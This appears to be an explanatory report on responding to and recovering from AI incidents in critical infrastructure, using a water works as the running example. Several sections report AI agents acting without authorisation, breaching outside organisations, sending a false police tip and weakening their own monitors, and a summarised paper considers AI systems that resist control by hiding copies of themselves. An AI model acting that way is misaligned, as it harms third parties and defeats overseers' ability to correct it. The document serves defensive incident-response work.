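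Voluntary guidance may also carry legal weight. Crowell & Moring expects CISA's CI Fortify initiative to be hard to ignore after an incident and to raise expectations in regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and litigation. The National Law Review expects the October practices of NIST, NSA and CISA to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

The October practices and CI Fortify could conflict. The October practices favour shutting down an agent automatically, while CI Fortify tells operators to keep essential services running in isolation. An operator that shuts down a pump controller and loses the supply has followed the October practices but not CI Fortify. Its best defence is a record of its reasons, made at the time of the decision.

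### Emergency orders

Governments can also intervene in an emergency. Section 215A of the US Federal Power Act provides for grid security orders, and the Australian government has powers to intervene in critical infrastructure.

An official who orders an AI system offline is likely to know less about the plant than the night-shift analyst. The operator can help by keeping a short list of its AI systems, showing what each does, what stops without it and how long the handover takes. CISA asks US operators to know which federal agency coordinates their sector in a crisis, such as the Department of Energy for power or the Environmental Protection Agency for water, and to set up backup ways of reaching it. Staff also need a way to check that an order is genuine, because an attacker could easily use a forged one to make a plant disconnect its own protection.

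### Shutting down infrastructure as a last resort

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes far more drastic responses, for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. An AI system needs computers, networks and power to keep running, and at global scale it also needs factories and robots, so authorities could contain it by taking those away.

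The paper sorts the responses by severity. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility, for example by isolating a system or monitoring it more closely. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres, cut networks or disable robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including power and production, across wide areas.

The paper also distinguishes AI systems that deliberately resist control from accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that staff can reset quickly, like trading halts in a falling share market. Containing a hostile system requires deliberate steps, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until someone verifies that the threat has gone.

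Gruetzemacher writes that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future, and would require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. In general, a measure is warranted only when the damage from the incident is at least roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause. The comparison also has to account for uncertainty, so if officials are only 10 per cent sure that the threat is real, the incident has to threaten at least ten times the damage of the shutdown.

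The strongest objection is that such evidence may not be available in time. The paper leaves detection and verification outside its scope, and Gruetzemacher concedes that high confidence may be hard to obtain quickly. He suggests that some facilities might need instructions to shut down by default if nobody can reach the people in charge. That would be dangerous, because CISA tells operators to expect communications to fail in an ordinary conflict. A cut cable or a deliberate attack on telephone networks could therefore trigger the shutdown even if no AI had gone rogue.

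A shutdown might also fail to remove the threat. A capable system could hide copies of itself on consumer devices and restart when the power returns. Authorities would then have to leave services off while they searched for the copies, and the harm from the outage would grow each day. AI systems spread across borders, so one country could black out its own cities without stopping the system.

Gruetzemacher wants the circuit breakers to disconnect the AI system if the breakers themselves are compromised. This is a safe default in a data centre, but it causes an overflow at a plant where the AI system controls a tank and the fallback needs six minutes to take over.

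He acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are vague, that the paper does not explain how responders would tell an accident from a hostile system, and that a usable version would need much more work. It is an early conceptual framework that nobody has tested. But its advice to make shutdowns less harmful in advance, through stored food, medical supplies and backup power, is useful even if such an emergency never happens. For example, a water works with tanks, fuel and a crew that can run the pumps by hand is better prepared for any long power cut.

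### When a supplier withdraws a model

In June 2026, a US government order to cut off access to AI models reached users through their supplier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the company's receipt of the export-control directive to 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

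The directive took effect at once. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the weaknesses found this way were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. This is Anthropic's account,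 and the government may have had information it did not share.

Anthropic's statement does not mention any effect on infrastructure, but the case shows how little warning an operator might get. If the chlorine model had run on Fable 5, the works would have been without it for 18 days. At the rates assumed earlier, that adds a risk of an uncaught drift of about 0.009, or 1 in 113. If twelve works had relied on the same model, the chance of at least one having an uncaught drift because of the suspension would be roughly 1 in 10. An AI controller filling a tank would have needed an automatic fallback, because no supplier could have given four minutes' notice of an order it had only just received.

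The US order would have cut off a European plant's access to the model, although neither the plant nor its regulator had a say in it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* regards the order as an escalation and advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A US plant with one foreign engineer on the night shift could face a similar problem even if the supplier could keep serving US citizens.

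In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An operator that keeps a second supplier's model in reserve could therefore lose both at once. A simple on-site controller is a safer fallback because the operator can run it without anyone's permission.

### What contracts should cover

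Participants in NIST's May workshop noted that model companies, cloud hosts and resellers may control the technical records an operator needs in an incident and the means of fixing the fault, ExecutiveGov reports. They called for contracts with audit rights, incident notices, commitments on evidence and clear lines of communication. The National Law Review says customers should also review terms on cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity. Crowell & Moring suggests checking for technical and commercial arrangements that could prevent a plant from isolating itself.

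The table turns this advice into terms that the water works could ask for. The wording and the figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible term | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Planned withdrawal | Notice at least as long as the works needs to test a replacement | With 30 days' notice and six weeks of testing, the works would be without the system for 12 days |
| Forced withdrawal | A call to the control room as soon as the law allows | The supervisor can start the fallback instead of discovering the loss from a pump |
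| Loss of the service | A written, tested description of what each output does when the model stops | Staff can compare it with the handover time |
| Isolation | The right to disconnect, and software that runs without the supplier's licence server | Otherwise the plant may stop some time after the link is cut |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of suspecting that an agent has reached the works' systems | Staff can revoke access while it still matters |
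| Evidence | Preservation of the model version, logs and tool calls, with access for investigators | A works that rents its model does not hold these |
| Repairs | No change to a live model without the supervisor's agreement | A supplier's rollback could disturb the process |

A clause requiring advance notice would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic had none to give. Contract terms on fallback are therefore more valuable than terms on warning. Compensation for a breach also comes too late to prevent an accident such as a tank overflowing.

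EU law will require some of these terms, but not always between the parties that need them. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The works is usually neither the provider nor a supplier, so it is not a party to this agreement and has to negotiate its own terms on incidents and withdrawal.

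The works may also become a provider without meaning to. If its engineers use a general-purpose AI system to control chlorine dosing, they may turn it into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly stated that its product was not to be used this way. Engineers should check for such a statement before they start, because it would leave the works with the legal duties and little help in meeting them.

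A small utility is unlikely to persuade a large AI company to change its standard terms. It can buy jointly with other utilities, or through an equipment supplier that accepts responsibility for the whole controller. If neither the AI company nor the equipment supplier will promise what the utility needs, it can still use the model for advice without letting it control the valves.

### How late victims hear

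An AI agent can also harm an organisation that never bought it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, covers the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. The four companies gave about 30 accounts of agents acting without authorisation in training or evaluation, but the writer counts over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Services Australia's Medicare portal.

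According to this account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

These delays have different causes. In the Philadelphia case, the company did not know, so better monitoring would have helped, but a contract requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have changed nothing. A deadline can work when a company knows and waits. The 84-day figure doesn't show how long OpenAI knew before it told Australia, and it comes from one writer whose company has a commercial interest in incident response.

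Even so, long delays make containment almost impossible. An operator can't revoke access it doesn't know an agent has, and the evidence may be deleted before anyone looks for it. Organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. A victim told after 84 days has six days to copy the earliest logs, and one told after four months has already lost the first month. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's own logs for at least six months. An infrastructure operator could sensibly keep its access and network logs for the same period, which would have covered all three cases.

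The AI Act's reporting deadlines might not get the news to victims sooner, because providers report to authorities. Under the October practices, laboratories should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the practices are voluntary and set no deadline comparable to the EU's two days.

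More broadly, TechRadar argues that the practices suit laboratories better than the organisations their agents affect. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent when one reached it, so none belonged to the practices' main audience. The practices' definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection. The monitoring they describe covers the model, its harness, the host and the network, but not the identities and access tokens an agent uses to act in someone else's systems. Under the practices, a laboratory revokes only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and revoke the rest.

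Some of this criticism is too harsh. Guidance that prevents an agent from escaping also protects the people it might have reached, and agencies already treat attacks through hidden instructions as cybersecurity incidents. The writer himself praises the practices as the first joint government attempt at the problem. But the central point holds for infrastructure operators, because a laboratory can follow every practice, shut down its agent and consider the incident contained while the agent's access token still gives access to the water works' maintenance system.

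The works can prepare for this without waiting for better guidance. It can publish a security contact who answers at night, so that a laboratory knows whom to call. When a call comes, staff should treat the event as an intrusion, revoke every permission the agent obtained, and search for anything it left behind, such as new linked applications, altered code or scheduled jobs. They should also make their own report to the authorities. A US bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, ExecutiveGov reports, but the board would not be a regulator.

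## Returning an AI system to service and rehearsing the decision

When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, customers could use the model again immediately. A plant that had run without it for 18 days would still have had to decide whether to put it back in control. Staff face that decision after any containment, and they usually have more time to make it than they had to respond to the alarm.

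### What each authority has to show

The security authority has to show that the compromise is gone. Nobody can prove this, because an intruder may have left something that no search has found. A workable test is whether staff have rebuilt everything the intruder could have changed, replaced every credential the intruder could have copied, and closed the route the intruder used to get in. If the AI system acted without instructions and no intruder was involved, the security authority has to show that new limits would stop the same actions.

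The safety authority has to show that the system still behaves as it did when engineers approved it. That approval covers one version of the model, with particular settings and sensors, so it does not cover a newer model that the supplier offers as the clean replacement.

The operational authority has to show that the process is ready for the system to return to service. The supervisor may reasonably refuse during the morning peak, or when a tank is close to overflowing, even if the server is clean and the model is sound.

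If the three can't agree, the AI system should stay out of service for as long as the fallback remains adequate. But a long absence wears out the crew and may leave a protective function missing, so whoever refuses the return should say what evidence would change their answer, and the three should meet again on a fixed date. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't observe why an AI system acted may misjudge the extent of an incident and suspend far too much. Not knowing why the system acted could also make a suspension last too long.

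Staff may have to decide whether to return an AI system to service before they know what caused the incident. Brennen (2026) says in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, that finding the cause can take weeks. She wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan for those weeks, written before the system is deployed. Until staff know the cause, the water works could let the pump adviser give advice again but should not put an AI system in control.

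Finding no intruder is a poor reason to reconnect an AI system, because the system may have failed without one. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 per cent were unintentional. Those incidents predate today's AI agents, so the share at a modern plant could be quite different.

### The steps of a return

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the recovery checks in the October 2026 practices of NIST, NSA and CISA. Most of these checks would suit the server that the water works disconnected at 2:40.

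Staff first copy the evidence, because rebuilding the server destroys it. They then rebuild from a verified baseline, a saved copy checked for tampering. The baseline includes the model's weights, the harness code, the packaged software it runs in and the settings of its tools. Staff can check it by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with one that engineers recorded at approval and stored offline. The most recent backup may be a bad choice because intruders can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did for eight weeks in Ireland's health service.

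The clean copy will have the same weakness as the old one until somebody fixes it. Restoring a system may also require a licence server or a link to the business network. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* reports that CISA flags this dependency. A plant that is still isolated can't reach the server or the business network.

For incidents during training, the agencies want a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. A works that retrains its pump adviser every month on recorded settings has a similar problem, because the next version may learn from an intruder's settings if staff leave data from the night of the incident in the training data.

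Before restarting the system, staff check its monitors, logs, network allowlist, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits. They should test these controls, not just read the settings. A tester should try to contact an unlisted address and confirm that the gateway blocks and logs the attempt, then press stop and time the switch to the fallback.

The agencies also want operators to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. Running the model again may not reproduce what it did, so staff should use a copy of the plant's systems to send the model's recorded requests through the new gateway and see which ones get through. This tests the controls but does not predict what the model will do next. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies accept AI systems as attackers in such tests only where out-of-scope actions could not harm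 critical systems.

The process may have changed while the model was disconnected. Suppose a technician replaced the chlorine sensor. Both sensors report the chlorine level as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, but the old one covered 0 to 5 milligrams per litre and the new one covers 0 to 10. At 12 milliamps the water contains 5 milligrams per litre, but the restored model still uses the old range and calculates 2.5. The model could therefore let a dangerous dose through even though every file matches the approved version. To catch such changes, the safety engineer needs a list of everything staff changed after the disconnection.

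Next, the AI system runs in advisory mode, where it receives live data and makes proposals while the fallback keeps control. If it makes 299 proposals without a serious error, and the cases are independent, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious errors is below 1 per cent. An agent that proposes forty valve adjustments an hour would reach 299 in under eight hours. But one quiet night contains few different situations, so the works should keep the system in advisory mode for several days, including morning peaks.

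Dangerous chlorine drifts are too rare to wait for, so engineers have to test the chlorine model on simulated ones. If the model catches 29 varied simulated drifts in a row, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, the rate assumed earlier.

Good behaviour in advisory mode is weak evidence of security, because an intruder can wait until the system regains authority. It also doesn't show how the process will respond once the system's proposals take effect. The works should therefore restore authority in stages, as in this illustrative plan for an AI system that sets pump speeds.

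| Stage | What the AI system may do | What staff need before the next stage | Who must agree to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Nothing on the live plant | Verified files, new credentials, and controls that worked when tested | Security authority |
| Advice | Propose settings from live data | Several days, including morning peaks, without a serious error | Safety authority and supervisor |
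| Limited control | Set one pump within a narrow range, by day | A successful handover to the fallback and back | All three authorities |
| Full control | Set all the pumps | A review after a month | Not applicable |

If the system makes a request to an unknown address and the request is blocked, the system should go back to the test copy. If it makes an unsafe proposal, it should go back to doing no more than giving advice. A utility that uses the same product at twelve stations should restore it at one station first.

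The agencies ask organisations to document the decision to resume and the risk they are still accepting. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied with that risk. At the water works, the duty executive's approval should add to the safety engineer's, not replace it.

### Evidence against restoration

Investigators want to keep the server as it is, but the supervisor wants it back in service. Rebuilding it overwrites the disk, and even a restart erases the memory. Meanwhile, the process runs on the fallback, which costs $30,000 an hour in the earlier example.

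At that price, a $20,000 spare server pays for itself in 40 minutes. Staff can restore the system on the spare while investigators keep the original. Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to a data-theft scenario in *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide for manufacturers. They disconnect a virtual machine, take a snapshot of it, isolate the local database of past readings and check that a duplicate in the cloud works. The scenario involves conventional control systems, but staff could treat an AI system's host the same way.

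Without a spare, staff should copy data in the order it will disappear, which is usually memory, then logs that the system overwrites, then the disk. Suppose copying the memory takes 20 minutes and copying the disk takes six hours. If the fallback can run all day, staff should copy both. If the crew can keep up hand testing for only another hour, staff will have to skip the disk copy but should still complete the checks before restart. The agencies allow this choice because they ask for evidence only "to the extent necessary" for the investigation. Staff should record what they gave up and who agreed to it.

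The conflict is smaller when the evidence is stored outside the AI server. TechRadar advises companies to rely on logs created by the systems an agent acts on, and to keep those logs out of the agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors. Investigators would then treat the agent's account of its actions only as a claim to check. At the water works, the pump controllers and the maintenance system could send their logs to a separate store, where they would survive a rebuild of the AI server.

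Brennen's list of topics for an incident policy includes the chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence and when. It also covers when to watch a suspect system and when to step in. Watching may reveal an intruder's other accounts, but the works should step in if the intruder can reach the dosing controls.

In hospitals, an AI system's logs may also contain patient records that privacy rules require the hospital to delete. The National Law Review suggests reconciling evidence rules with privacy duties and retention schedules before an incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging guidance should cover forensic evidence from AI systems, so more specific advice may follow.

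### What tabletop exercises have tested

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident and the participants explain what they would do. CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. Most of the participants CISA lists are AI, cloud and security companies, such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks.

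The exercise covered incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or connected systems and information, which is how the security team defines harm. A safety engineer would also have asked what the process loses when someone disconnects the AI system.

Scale AI hosted a later exercise that came closer to that question. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and infrastructure organisations that were adding AI to their operations tested a draft playbook. CISA published the playbook in 2025 and credits about 150 specialists across the two exercises with shaping it.

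The playbook is the main public result of the exercises, and its stated purpose is collaboration between government and industry. CISA has posted the scenario for the first exercise only. No public account seems to describe how long participants took to contain the AI system, or whether anyone objected that isolating it might be unsafe. The exercises are good evidence that agencies and companies wanted clearer ways to share information, but they provide only weak evidence about joint decisions inside a plant.

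*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that, according to participants, an attack on an AI-enabled system needs a different playbook from a typical hack. In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the exercise, josephtlucas doubts this and expects existing procedures in each field to adapt. Both views are partly right about returning a system to service. Staff rebuild an AI server much like any other, but a clean rebuild does not show that the model will behave as approved.

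The same post calls "information sharing" too broad a problem and recommends asking what information each party lacks and why others withhold it. In an exercise, the water works could ask whether the supplier would tell it that night if other customers had seen the same fault.

Later exercises have not filled the gap. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon in April 2026 for a half-day exercise on using AI agents in cyber defence. The companies it names are technology firms, not infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that in October CISA's acting director said, without giving a date, that the agency was preparing to launch a tabletop programme on isolation and recovery.

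An operator can run its own tabletop exercise. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes the security researcher Brian Donohue, who warns that many tabletops have no clear plan and produce no measurable outcome. Another practitioner in the article suggests that technical staff practise the documented procedure while someone notes every step they improvise. A consultant to energy companies adds obstacles to the exercise, such as a chief information officer stuck in a lift.

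In the water works exercise, the obstacle could be a safety engineer who doesn't answer the phone. The exercise should continue until the participants have agreed on returning the system to service, because that decision requires different evidence than the decision to disconnect it.

Tabletop exercises are inexpensive and can quickly reveal that two people each think the other makes the decision. But a participant can say "we switch to manual" without anyone having to find the valve, so these exercises don't test whether staff can actually make the switch.

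### Cyber ranges and live tests

A cyber range is a practice network that people can attack without harming a real service. For NATO's Locked Shields exercise in 2026, the Sans Institute, a training body, prepared a power-generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* explains that 16 teams would have to defend the system while keeping the power flowing. A team could not succeed by disconnecting everything, so the exercise tests the conflict between security and keeping the service running, though no real customers depend on the outcome.

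Infrastructure staff also took part in Cyber Coalition 2026, a seven-day NATO exercise. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that 18 people from the energy company ESB joined the Irish contingent, and that one of its two teams lost its virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes. *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that a lead planner confirmed the exercise does not use AI. If so, it gave participants no practice in containing an AI system.

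Tests on real networks can show whether staff notice an intruder at all. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks that CISA carried out on two infrastructure organisations at their request, and whose results it published in August 2026. At one organisation, CISA's team took over several workstations and moved to other systems without the security centre ever raising an alarm, so an isolation plan would have been useless there. At the other, the security centre caught and isolated the first intrusion, but Bennet does not mention whether isolation affected service.

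A live isolation test disconnects a real system from a running process. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that CISA staff argue that only a test of the whole system shows whether a plan works. The agency is assessing whether operators can isolate and recover, but its results do not seem to be public. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a live test of isolating an AI system from critical infrastructure.

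The water works could start the test on a quiet afternoon with the tank half full and a second crew on site. Staff would revoke the AI system's credentials, let the fallback run through the next morning's peak, and then return the system in stages. The test could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so the safety authority has to approve it and set the level at which staff stop the test.

A rehearsal held in the afternoon with extra staff won't show how the works copes at two in the morning. The works can test part of that separately, without touching the plant, by phoning the safety engineer at that hour.

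### Measures to record

Four measures would show whether an operator is getting better at these decisions. They apply to real incidents and live tests, but in a tabletop exercise they would record only what people expect to happen.

| Measure | What to record | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | Time from the first alarm until a check confirms that the AI system can no longer act | Single cases involving other systems, such as just over 70 minutes at Colonial Pipeline; none found for AI systems in infrastructure |
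| Handover time | Time from the cut until the fallback has effective control | None found for AI systems in infrastructure |
| Service delivered while isolated | Output in each hour as a share of the target, with critical customers listed separately | Rough figures from other outages, such as the Irish hospitals that cancelled services; none found for isolating an AI system |
| Wrongful isolations | Isolations of a system that later proved sound, with the service lost | None found |

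The first measure can make a plant that detects incidents late look better than it should. If Anthropic had contained its model within 5 minutes of discovering the false police tip, the measure would have been 5 minutes, excluding the 72 days before. Investigators should therefore also estimate when the incident began. The CSIRO review recommends timing every step up to effective containment, which would show where the rest of the delay arises.

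Averages can mislead too. If five handovers take 3, 3, 4, 4 and 9 minutes, the average is 4.6 minutes, but a tank that overflows after 5 minutes would overflow in one of the five. Similarly, a waterworks that delivers 90 per cent of its daily target may have left the town without water for more than two hours.

Operators following CI Fortify can measure their output against the service targets they have already set. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* that CISA and the Army are also working on resilience metrics for defence infrastructure. Neither effort seems to have produced public results yet.

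Reviewers should take the most care when interpreting wrongful isolations. In the earlier example, a team that isolated the system at every alarm would be wrong 91 per cent of the time, even with an accurate detector. Reviewers should record separately whether each isolation was reasonable on the evidence at the time, as the Colonial supervisor's order was. They should also count the cases in which staff left a compromised system connected for too long, because otherwise a team that never isolated anything would have a perfect record.

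A plant that isolates an AI system twice a year would need ten years to collect 20 cases. Operators could learn faster by pooling anonymous records, including those of live tests. NIST's planned community of interest on AI incidents is meant to exchange lessons and might be a suitable place to share these records.
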